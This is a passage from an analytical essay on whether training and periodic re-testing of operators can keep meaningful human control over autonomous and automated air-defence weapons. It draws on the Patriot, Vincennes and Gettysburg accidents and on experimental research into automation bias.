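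A related worry is that operators might remain certified after they have lost meaningful control over the weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, argues that safeguards can remain in name only when there are more targets than any operator can review. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment and do not become a "rubber stamp" for the machine. A certificate earned in a simulator with three targets would not show that an operator would still use their own judgment when faced with 300.

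The best reply is that assessment and restriction can go together. Amoroso and Tamburrini include training in the same proposed treaty that would ban weapons operating without human supervision, and Article 36 pairs its reviews with a new legal duty. Ship and base defences are already in service, and people near them benefit if their crews are competent, whatever the outcome of the Geneva talks. If tests showed that most certified crews failed to catch false labels, critics would have strong evidence against relying on human vetoes, though armed forces would be tempted to keep such results secret.

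This reply works much better for weapons that target missiles than for weapons that target people. Part of the case for a ban is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, and that objection still applies when an excellent operator leaves the decision to the machine. Assessing operators is not a reason to permit a weapon that makes this decision, and advocates of assessment should say so.

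### Misplaced blame

Assessment could also shift blame from designers and commanders to operators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A certificate could make this worse, because it records that the operator was able to control the weapon.

Responsibility for autonomous weapons is already hard to assign. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* warns of an accountability gap for acts that no commander or operator intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini list commanders, supervisors, manufacturers, programmers and weapon reviewers among those who might be responsible, and note that each could claim to have played only a limited role. That claim would be weakest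 for an operator who had recently passed an assessment. Manufacturers in the United States have a strong defence because, according to Technology and Society, they are immune from liability for battlefield accidents.

Two accidents described in the same article, neither involving an autonomous weapon, show that focusing on the person who fires the weapon can be misleading. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers had missed the error. Even the most rigorous assessment of the pilot would not have prevented the bombing. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

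Good records can protect operators as well as expose them. If an operator is blamed for missing a false label, test results showing that most certified colleagues miss it too are a strong defence. But the operator's lawyer has to be able to see those results, and a service that designed the course, bought the weapon and holds the data has little incentive to hand them over. A scheme that assessed operators but not commanders, and didn't require investigators to examine the design, would probably deserve the objection. Work's list of causes is a useful model because it includes faulty design, inadequate testing and bad intelligence as well as operator error.

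### Too little information to control anything

Even a competent operator cannot control a weapon that gives no usable information. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a weapon must present its data in terms people can understand and explain why it suggests an action or is about to take one. They consider weapons that fail these requirements incompatible with meaningful control, and note that deep neural networks, the kind of AI behind much image recognition, mostly fail them. They add that training and design together are no "panacea", since someone must also decide which choices to reserve for people.

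They concede that defences against sudden attacks, such as the battery, may have to act faster than anyone can follow an explanation. For these they suggest simpler aids, such as colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. Puscas warns that displays meant to reveal an AI system's reasoning also add complexity, which can compromise human control.

This objection is correct, and it mainly affects the order of work. A service should first test whether its best operators, rested and well trained, can tell right labels from wrong ones using only what the console shows them. If they cannot, certification serves no purpose, and the commander needs a better display or a more restrictive mode. If they can, the service can reasonably test whether the operator on a given shift can too.

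## What do accidents show about operators and their training?

Much of the public evidence on how crews behave when a console shows a wrong label comes from accident investigations. Three cases bear directly on training. Patriot missile systems attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg attacked two American jets in December 2024. All three involve crews of older automated air defences, but only the Patriot crews were supervising a weapon that could select a target and fire by itself. On the two cruisers, the captain decided to fire.

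### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Like the air-base battery, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode that fires unless the operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both incidents. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army asked the laboratory to study what had gone wrong.

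In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself against such missiles, and it fired.

Commanders then wanted each target checked again before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Later, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

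Lack of time explains the second incident poorly. Having the launchers on standby had given the crew a pause, and the tactical director ended it without realising what would follow. Sharkey attributes both incidents to demanding a fast veto from operators, and time was certainly short. According to Hawley, a battery facing a ballistic missile often cannot wait for permission from the Air Force.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, put more weight on equipment and procedures. It found that the military identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer, had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries also received little information from other air-defence systems. The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in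 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. Its task force was also supposed to examine training and personnel management, according to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), but the public summary has little on either, and the full report is classified.

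### Certified crews with the wrong skills

The Patriot crews had passed their units' certification, which was required before they could join the operational rotation. Hawley argues that training before the war focused on getting crews certified at the expense of skill. Crews were judged ready if they carried out set procedures correctly, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew could therefore meet the standard without showing that it could recognise a wrong classification.

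Hawley had anticipated this in an unpublished 1992 paper on the human problems of automated air defence. The 1991 Gulf War had convinced the Army that automatic mode worked, and it then reduced its crews' experience and training. Some of the same kinds of incident occurred in operational tests before 2003, and the Army did not act on those either.

Repeating the certification more often would have done little good, because the crews would presumably have passed again. A periodic review that put false tracks into a simulator would have been much more likely to expose their excessive trust in the system. But the Army already had test results and failed IFF exercises to learn from, so another review would have helped only if someone had been obliged to respond to its findings.

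The confusion over the launchers shows a different kind of weakness. The standby arrangement was at most a few weeks old when it failed, so a yearly review would almost certainly have missed the problem. A short drill on the day commanders introduced it might have shown that "ready" now meant "fire". This supports rechecking crews after changes in procedure as well as software.

Hawley's main recommendation is hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch operators and deepen their understanding of the system. Crews should learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. He also wants developers to test people and the machine together while they can still change the design.

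The Army adopted part of this. It accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to query the system about its classifications. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still left the job before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

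That result deserves more weight than the accidents because the crews in the tests were not chosen for having failed. But Hawley gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how often crews made mistakes or whether the new training reduced the rate. The account also comes from one insider and bears out his own earlier warning, though the board of inquiry supports him on the drills.

He is less hopeful about training than his recommendations suggest. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex one reliably. He also warns that the extreme situations in which an operator most needs to intervene are hard to reproduce in simulators. If he is right, testing would still be worthwhile, partly because it would show what a service should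 stop asking its operators to do.

The quickest remedy in 2003 was a restriction on firing, not a change in training. After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to engage, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have hindered defence against them.

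### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor data and the operators' actions at their consoles.

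The ship detected the aircraft at 06:47 GMT, 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, the identification supervisor briefly picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. To follow a target, an operator had to move the equipment's range setting by hand. The supervisor had left it on the area around Bandar Abbas, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody pursued the idea.

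The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. The captain held his fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to engage. As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly called out, eventually yelling, that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. The captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05. He had known about the aircraft for roughly four minutes, but General George Crist of US Central Command estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide.

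The machine's data were correct in this case. The recordings show an airliner climbing normally in its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The crew over-relied on each other more than on automation, so Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias, although people often cite it in debates about automated weapons. The reviewers used the term "scenario fulfilment" for the way a person who is already sure of what is happening may reject data that do not fit. The displays made this easier because the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so they had to check it on a separate readout. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for better displays.

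In April the ship had held the highest ratings for training and readiness, and examiners had found it fully capable of coordinating air defence for a group of ships. The Navy then sent it to the Gulf at short notice, so it missed two exercises designed for the region. It made up some of the training in the Philippines, where the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic. The crew relied mainly on encrypted IFF, which identifies friendly military aircraft but cannot distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner, because neither replies to the encrypted signal. The crew could therefore do well in the exercise without practising that distinction, which it had to make in July.

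The captain had also reorganised his team for the Gulf and moved his best air-defence officer to a new position. A less experienced officer, qualified only through on-the-job training, took over as the ship's air-warfare coordinator. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check on the information reaching the captain, though he accepted that the captain could not reasonably have foreseen that effect from earlier drills.

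A repeat of the April assessment would probably have produced the same high ratings, but a better-designed review could have found two of the weaknesses. An examiner could have had a team member call out a false altitude in a simulated attack and watched whether anyone looked at a console. The captain normally left the readout to others, so this was a settled habit of the kind a periodic review can catch. A formal test for the air-warfare coordinator would also have led reviewers to ask whether on-the-job training was enough.

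It is much less certain that either would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted that this error alone decided the outcome, since the silent aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle. Testing the crew would not have given the captain more time or moved the fighting away from a civilian air route.

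Crist also suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews of complex warships, with measures of human performance built into battle simulations. This was an early official proposal to measure people under the conditions in which they are most likely to fail, though its aim was to study the effect of overload on crews in general, not to examine each operator regularly.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

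Thirty-six years later, Gettysburg, which also had Aegis, was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen answered American air strikes with drones and cruise missiles. As the carrier's jets returned, Gettysburg fired at two of them within about a minute. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

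According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people aboard Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The system labeled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing for weeks. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

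The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on duty did not know that IFF was not working. A missing friendly reply is not evidence of an enemy when IFF has failed, but an operator who believes the equipment works will treat it as such. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, and for failing to spot warning signs or voice their concerns. Over-reliance on the equipment is a fair description of what happened here, though not of what happened on Vincennes.

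Investigators also faulted the training, chiefly because the ships had trained together so little. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea a few days before the incident. One official told investigators that a joint exercise had lasted two days and that participants had moved down a list, with no chance to retry anything that did not work. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge a decision strongly enough.

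An annual test of individual operators could easily have missed all this, since each might have performed well alone on working equipment. A simulated raid when the ship rejoined the group, with friendly jets returning and IFF switched off, would have revealed far more. If the crew did badly, someone would then have had to keep the ship out of its air-defence role, which is hard to do in the middle of a campaign. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency, although both problems were at least partly known before anyone fired.

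Testing operators would not have fixed the IFF fault, which affected ships across the fleet, a Navy officer told The War Zone. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has begun 15 training initiatives. Because the Navy changed the software and the training together, a fall in such errors would not show which change had worked.

### Accidents are a biased sample

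Accident investigations and much of the research that builds on them focus on crews that shot down the wrong aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the operator's role through Iran Air 655, two other airliners shot down in 2014 and 2020, and the Patriot incidents. Such cases can show how supervision fails but not how often, because nobody has assembled a comparable set of cases in which an operator noticed that an aircraft was mislabelled and stopped the shot.

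The Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on what the errors are compared with. Two of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is 18 per cent, but two losses in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that the 60 or so batteries in the field may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur. None of these figures measures the operators' performance, which would require knowing how many wrong classifications appeared on their screens and how many they caught. Crews with the same rote training also took part in the nine engagements of real missiles, at least eight of which succeeded.

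The Vincennes inquiry counted some uneventful encounters. In the month before the shoot-down, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Most of those crews were probably under less pressure than the Vincennes crew. Still, a study of how they identified aircraft might have shown whether taking a colleague's word without checking the console was a fault of one team or normal practice in the Navy.

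Hindsight also affects verdicts on operators. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director on the grounds that there was enough information to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this obvious hindsight bias, because the evidence looks clear only to someone who already knows there was no ballistic missile. He thinks the crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

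The two Navy cases show how much a review's outcome depends on the standard applied. Each captain misunderstood what was in the air around him, and his team failed to correct him. Crowe judged the captain of Vincennes by what he believed at the time and found that he had no other prudent course. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain against all the information available to him and found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose. The circumstances differed, and Gettysburg's captain may well have had better information within reach. But the Vincennes captain's decision would have been much harder to defend under the Gettysburg standard, because a console a few feet away from him showed a correct altitude.

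Operators' memories can also be unreliable. Several members of the Vincennes crew testified that the airliner was descending, and the ship's first report to its headquarters contained the same account. Investigators might have believed it if they had not had tapes of the console data, which showed otherwise.

Armed forces investigate their own accidents and decide what to publish. The Navy redacted many of the Gettysburg report's conclusions, including the action it took against individuals, so outsiders cannot tell how it divided responsibility among operators, commanders and the people who maintained the equipment.

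Accident reports are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how good operators are. Hawley says specialists in his field can predict quite well what kinds of error a system will produce, but not how many there will be or when. An examiner could test crews that have never had an accident on a false track from Patriot, a mistaken verbal report from Vincennes and a silent IFF failure from Gettysburg.

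## Does training reduce over-reliance on automated advice?

Hawley wanted Patriot crews to practise on tough cases, which assumes that people can learn to catch a machine's mistakes. Laboratory experiments partly support that assumption. Some kinds of training have reduced how often people follow wrong advice, or how often they miss a problem because an automated aid missed it too. No kind has eliminated either error, and the benefit has mostly been limited to one type of failure. Most of the experiments tested students, and others tested pilots, army cadets or members of the public. None tested operators of autonomous weapons or crews of older automated weapons.

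### How people err with an automated aid

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automation raised no alarm. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that isolates the effect of having an automated aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could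 fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, although checking the gauges or map would have shown that each instruction was wrong.

These students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. A course that taught them the correct figure might therefore have made them trust it more. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

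The aid was still worth having. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Good training would keep that advantage and remove some of the errors. This would probably be harder for a missile battery than for Skitka's simulator, because a battery operator has no instrument known to be always right.

### Warnings, orders and prompts

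Skitka then tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who worked in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

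Neither the order to check nor the prompt made a significant difference. Crews that had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews that had heard only that they could check. That reduction of about a third, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, is fairly large for a spoken briefing. But these crews still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and they made as many omission errors as the others.

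The difference may arise because a wrong instruction gives people something to check at a particular moment. When an aid gives no alert, they have to keep looking at everything, and knowing about the bias does not make that less tiring.

Working in pairs did not reduce either error. The second student had to solve arithmetic problems while helping to watch the display, so the result is weak evidence against adding a second operator who only checks. Like the accidents on Vincennes and Gettysburg, though, it gives reason to doubt that simply putting more people near a console will help.

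The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns against relying too heavily on AI. This warning is closer to the order to check in Skitka's study than to the study's lesson about errors. Her results suggest that operators would benefit more from learning how these errors happen than from being told again to be careful.

The best-known review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), seems more pessimistic. It concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is consistent with Skitka's results if "prevent" means eliminate, since her best-trained crews still made many errors. Training could still be worthwhile despite the review's conclusion, because a one-third reduction in wrong engagements would easily justify a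 short lesson.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Long experience is therefore poor evidence that an operator still checks the labels. A commander might reduce complacency more by relieving the operator of radio duties during a raid than by assigning another course.

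### Experiencing failures in training

People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being told that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, but later excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid alerted them when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs, and they could check it against the underlying readings.

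All the students received a warning that the aid might fail. For half of them, it handled all ten faults in training correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

At that first miss, 80 per cent of the students who had received only the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. This is the largest training effect in any of these experiments, but it rests on a difference of about six people. At the second miss, three faults later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned group had learned almost as much from a single failure during the test as the other group had learned in training.

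The first aircraft that a missile battery misses or mislabels may be an airliner or a friendly jet returning to base. Training with simulated failures is useful mainly because it lets operators make their first mistake in a simulator. The result also suggests that operators who have recently dealt with a real failure need this training less than those whose equipment has worked perfectly for a year.

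The benefit did not carry over when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. Overall, 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. Most of those who made this error had not checked every reading they needed, but a fifth of them, about three people, had checked them all and still followed the aid. Getting people to check is therefore not enough if they cannot interpret the readings.

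An earlier experiment by the same Berlin group found the reverse. Students who saw the aid give false diagnoses in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when it gave no alert. Bahner and colleagues concluded that people trust each function of an aid separately, so training should include failures of all the main functions.

Practice with false "missile" labels would therefore probably not help the battery's operators notice an aircraft that the radar had failed to display, or a silent fault like the one in Gettysburg's identification equipment. An instructor could train operators on all three types of failure. But a software update may introduce a type that nobody anticipated, and these experiments give little reason to think earlier training would protect against it.

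In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected later behaviour more than time spent with the aid did. This fits the rapid learning of Bahner's warned group, and is another reason to base retraining decisions on the failures operators have seen as well as their hours at the console.

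Training on a simulator in which the computer is always right could lead operators to make more errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An instructor who removes false labels from the simulator to keep a lesson simple may be teaching operators to stop looking for them.

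### Accountability

Armed forces could also try to encourage operators to check automated advice by holding them accountable for their results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this on pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

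The second finding comes from an analysis done after the experiment, and it does not show that feeling accountable makes people check. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If so, an air force that wanted more such pilots might have to select them rather than train them.

One experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

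The two results may differ because the students' aid was wrong in two cases out of five, so anyone who decided to check it would soon have found an error and had a reason to keep checking. Pilots who check cockpit automation rarely find errors, so they have less reason to continue. Operators of a battery whose labels are nearly always right are in a similar position, so simply telling them that they are accountable will probably not reduce over-reliance much.

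### Knowledge of AI and reliance

All these aids were conventional automation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied advice attributed to AI in a military task. Their sample was much larger, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

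Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and one or more features were partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In the control rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

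Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with a little knowledge to trust AI most, because such people would know enough to be impressed by it but not enough to recognise its limits. The results roughly matched this expectation. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

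If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make complete beginners more likely to defer to AI. The AI curriculum that the White House ordered for national security staff would then need to go well beyond the basics. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions correctly.

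The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the drop to 16 per cent could partly reflect experts rejecting good advice. There is some evidence against this. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent with more background in AI.

Participants also did little better than guessing on average, getting 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when chance alone would have given 2.5. People can reasonably take advice on questions they cannot answer, so much of what looks like reliance on AI here may be ordinary uncertainty. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This suggests that teaching people to recognise aircraft might reduce over-reliance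 at least as much as teaching them about AI, although the experiment did not vary either kind of teaching.

Horowitz and Kahn defended using a survey of the public to learn about armed forces by arguing that few officials have long experience with AI, that there was no reason to expect soldiers to do this identification task differently, and that fairly junior personnel would do such work. These arguments justify using the survey to study how people react to an unfamiliar adviser, but they don't make it a good guide to trained air defenders, who know their own radar's weaknesses, work with the same system every day, and may kill someone if they are wrong.

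### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and Horowitz later tested their assumption about soldiers. In May 2025, they and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared 236 of the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

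Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other measured differences, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

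This is encouraging, but it is not a test of training. The cadets had chosen a military career and won places at a selective American academy, and nobody assigned them to different kinds of instruction. The comparison group came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the comparison group.

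The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it, and none of these factors significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets evidently differed in some way that mattered, but their greater knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause, yet they also conclude that education and training can mitigate such biases, which is a stronger claim than their design supports.

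The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when testing was described as still under way. The comparison group made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. Relying on test reports is sensible if they are accurate, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the testing described, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the description. An operator could similarly be misled by a system that had passed its tests in conditions unlike those in which it is used.

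Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Taken at face value, the similar rates mean that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them use good advice, but the figures probably overstate under-reliance. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The 516 cadet trials analysed are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept that answer therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice.

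Another possible remedy is to explain an AI system's reasoning to its users. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and check it independently. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A display that gave a reason for each "missile" label could therefore make a wrong label more convincing.

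### Comparing the kinds of training

| Measure | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on missing what the aid misses | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or on-screen prompt to check (Skitka) | No significant change | No significant change | Students |
| Lesson about the bias, with an order to check (Skitka) | About a third fewer errors | No significant change | Students |
| Missed alarms in training (Bahner and colleagues) | No change | 18 per cent erred at the first miss, against 80 per cent with only a warning; little difference at the second | Students |
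| False diagnoses in training (earlier Berlin experiment) | More thorough checking of diagnoses | No closer monitoring while the aid was silent | Simulator volunteers |
| Imposed accountability (Mosier and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change | Pilots |

A lesson about the bias takes few resources, and practice with failures seems to have the larger effect, so it would be reasonable to use both, though none of these experiments tested them together. The experiments also do not isolate the value of feedback. Bahner and colleagues describe feedback only for the students who experienced misses, so feedback may account for part of that group's advantage. Horowitz and Kahn gave everyone the same practice.

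Training could also replace over-reliance with under-reliance, which these experiments are poorly suited to detect. Skitka did not report whether the lesson made crews reject more correct instructions, and Bahner and colleagues did not count correct diagnoses that students refused to act on. Under-reliance is a concern because Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which even one failure dramatically reduced people's trust in automation. In their own experiment, students who had experienced misses called up about a third more readings per minute while the aid was silent. Such checking is useful when little is happening, but it could take attention from other tracks during a raid.

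When automated errors are rare, training that makes operators even slightly more suspicious could cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose again that the battery's computer mislabels one track in 2,000. A course that cuts the operator's chance of missing a wrong label from 40 to 20 per cent will prevent one such error in every 10,000 tracks. If it also makes the operator reject just 1 per cent more of the correct labels, it will cause about 100 new errors over the same tracks. This may be acceptable if rejecting a label means making a radio call and the alternative is shooting down an airliner, but not if rejecting a label means letting a missile through. Instructors should therefore mix false labels with many correct ones and score both kinds of error.

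The laboratory aids failed far more often than this. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, and Bahner's failed on three of 14 faults in the test. Frequent failures remind people to keep checking. An operator who sees many false labels in training but only a few a year at the console may soon go back to trusting the display.

It is unknown how soon the effect of training fades. Skitka tested her crews straight after instructing them. Bahner's students learned to find faults by hand on one day, and on another day they practised with the aid and took the test in a single four-hour session. These results therefore don't show whether retraining every month is better than retraining every two years. A service could find out by training some crews with failures and others without, then showing both groups an unfamiliar false label three and six months later.

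## How do armed forces already certify and re-test crews?

The US armed forces already re-test the crews of older weapons, often under rules far more detailed than the training clauses in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The closest models are the Army's certification of Patriot units, the Air Force's evaluation of crews who fly armed drones, and the Navy's certification of warships for air defence. Patriot crews are the most similar to the operator of the air-base battery, because their weapon can also select targets and fire by itself.

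### Patriot gunnery tables

Patriot units progress through 12 certifications called gunnery tables. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, Tables I to IV are for beginners, V to VIII are intermediate, and IX to XII are advanced. Table VIII matters most because passing it qualifies a unit for deployment.

To pass Table VIII, a battery must complete several tasks, including two drills that an evaluator can time and check step by step. In the "march order" drill, the crew prepares its equipment for a move, including the control station from which it fights. In the emplacement drill, it sets everything up again. The drills are worth testing because a battery that moves slowly may not survive, but they don't test whether the people in the control station would question a wrong label. Hawley made much the same complaint about the certification that Patriot crews had passed before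 the 2003 accidents.

Table VIII also certifies a unit rather than individual people. That makes sense for setting up launchers, which takes a team, but a unit's pass is weaker evidence of the console operator's ability, especially if the battery has changed operators since it passed.

### Evaluations of drone crews

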